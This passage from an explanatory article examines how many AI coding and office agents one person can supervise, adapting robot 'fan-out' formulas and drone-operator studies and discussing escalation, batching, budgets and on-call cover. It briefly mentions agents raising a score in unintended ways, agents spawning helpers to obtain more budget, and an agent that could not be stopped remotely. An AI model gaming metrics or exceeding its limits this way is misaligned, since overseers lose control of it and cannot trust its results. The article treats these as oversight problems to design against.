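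According to Vorwerck, auto mode lets Claude work nine times longer between interruptions, across all Claude Code use, than the previous default. If the time between interruptions rose from 20 minutes to 180, the formula would allow 180/5 + 1 = 37 agents.

No one should plan on supervising 37 agents, because Anthropic's figure measures the time between interruptions, whereas neglect time runs until the work is no longer good enough. Removing an approval prompt helps by keeping the agent from sitting idle, but it doesn't make the agent any less likely to go in the wrong direction. Olsen and Goodrich warn of the same problem with robots. By their simplest measure, a robot can be performing well because it is closing rapidly on its target, even as it drives into a dead end.

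Checks also take longer when agents do more work between them. Five minutes may be enough to review 20 minutes of an agent's work, but probably not three hours of it. If the checking time grew in proportion, to 45 minutes per check, the formula would give five agents again.

### Waiting and lost awareness

The formula assumes that someone attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting for their operator:

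fan-out = *t*<sub>alone</sub> / (*t*<sub>check</sub> + *t*<sub>wait</sub>) + 1

| Time alone | Each check | Average wait | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | None | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 |
| 180 minutes | 5 minutes | None | 37 |
| 180 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 |
| 180 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 |

A drone may have to wait because its operator is busy with another one. Agents can queue in the same way even when the average load looks manageable, because several may need checking at once. If one person oversees five agents that each run for an average of 20 minutes between checks, and each check takes an average of five minutes, a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times predicts that an agent will wait about six minutes on average for its check to begin. Only about three of the five agents will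 be working at any moment.

A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to lost situation awareness. They had 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. They counted a wait as lost awareness when a drone had a problem and the operator wasn't doing anything else. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue, so being busy doesn't explain the longer ones.

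All the participants had a map and a status panel covering every drone, so a screen that shows everything is not enough. Dots have an Activity View, which Keverenge describes as a way to watch and redirect ongoing work, but it helps only if the user looks at the right task in time.

When Cummings and Mitchell included the time drones spend waiting for the operator, their estimates of how many drones one person could handle fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The smallest drop, 36%, came with the most automated version, management by exception, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

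Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work. It backfired because operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and missed drones that needed immediate attention. A dashboard for agents could cause the same problem if it prompts supervisors to rearrange future tasks while a current one is going wrong.

Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to office agents. Waiting is also less dangerous for an office agent. An agent queued at an approval gate usually does no harm, whereas a drone that flies into a threat area while it waits can be shot down. Firms can therefore tolerate longer queues for agents. They have more reason to worry about an agent that has gone wrong and keeps working, because it isn't waiting for anyone's approval.

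Fan-out is also an upper limit, because it assumes the supervisor is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would reduce the five agents in the first example to three. People who also want to do their own work can supervise even fewer.

A team can measure how many agents one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving someone more robots than they can use and counting how many are working well at any time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use such a count to work out how much effort each interaction takes, which is hard to observe directly because most of it is thinking. If a programmer keeps four agents productive and each can work alone for 20 minutes, the formula gives nearly seven minutes per check, even if the programmer spends only one minute typing.

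Adding agents may stop helping before the supervisor runs out of time. Olsen and Goodrich note that robots in a crowded space get in each other's way. Two coding agents that edit the same files have a similar problem.

### Batches, escalation and budgets

A supervisor spends part of each check remembering what the agent was doing. Suppose four agents produce 12 questions in a day, and each question takes three minutes to recall the agent's work and two to answer. Answering them as they arrive takes an hour. Answering them in one sitting, agent by agent, takes 36 minutes because the supervisor only has to recall each agent's work once. But some agents may wait all day, and a long batch can cause the fatigue that made Anthropic's testers miss more commands.

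Batching suits work with a clear test of success. Zhou once started an agent at 10 pm that ran until 5 am and left three proposed code changes for the morning. His team uses such runs for tasks with a measurable score, so the agent can measure its progress. But an agent can raise a score in ways nobody wanted, so the person who reviews the results has to check how the agent raised it.

Urgent questions need to be escalated to a person who can answer immediately. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. If four agents each take 100 actions an hour and 10% reach the supervisor, that is 40 questions an hour. To stay within the chemical plants' limit of one alarm every ten minutes, the filter would have to handle 98.5% of actions by itself.

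False alarms also take up the supervisor's time. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the original fan-out formula for ignoring them. If half the interruptions are unnecessary and each takes as long as a real one, the supervisor spends twice as much time for every real problem.

Some firms require a person to approve an agent's messages to other people. Evan Magnussen, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve such messages, including emails. Zhou makes a similar exception for Claude's reviews of colleagues' code, and reads each one before it goes out. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting its product, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that auto mode is safe. But the rule makes sense because a sent message is hard to take back, and it is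 easy to apply because software can usually recognise a tool that sends messages.

At Garner Health, agents also pause when they can't find context they need. This relies on the model to decide when to escalate, so an agent that wrongly treats its context as complete won't pause.

Budgets limit the damage between checks. If ten agents may each spend $200 a day and nobody checks on them over a three-day weekend, they can spend $6,000. A single limit of $200 a day for the whole group would reduce that to $600. Helpers should share the budget of the agent that started them, or an agent could get more money by creating more helpers. The firm could also renew the budget only after someone has reviewed the work, instead of every midnight. The agents then run out of money if the supervisor stops checking, which is safe but may delay legitimate payments.

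### When the supervisor is away

An agent should not treat a lack of reply as permission to do anything irreversible. Before leaving an agent to run overnight, its user can consider whether it could do serious harm if nobody answered it until morning. If it could, the agent needs tighter limits or someone on call.

The person on call needs access to the agent as well as a phone number, since a colleague could not have stopped Yue's agent from elsewhere either. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that organisations can monitor the agents their teams share in ChatGPT and pause them if something goes wrong. Somebody other than an agent's creator can therefore stop it, provided the firm has decided who that is. Administrators also control which groups of users may create and share agents.

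Stand-ins also know less about the work. They can usually refuse or pause an action safely without knowing its history, but approving it takes more knowledge, so their authority to approve can be more limited. For example, a colleague covering for the bookkeeper could be allowed to hold any payment, but not to release one to a new account. A supplier who really had changed banks would then wait for payment until the bookkeeper returned, and the firm might owe a late fee.
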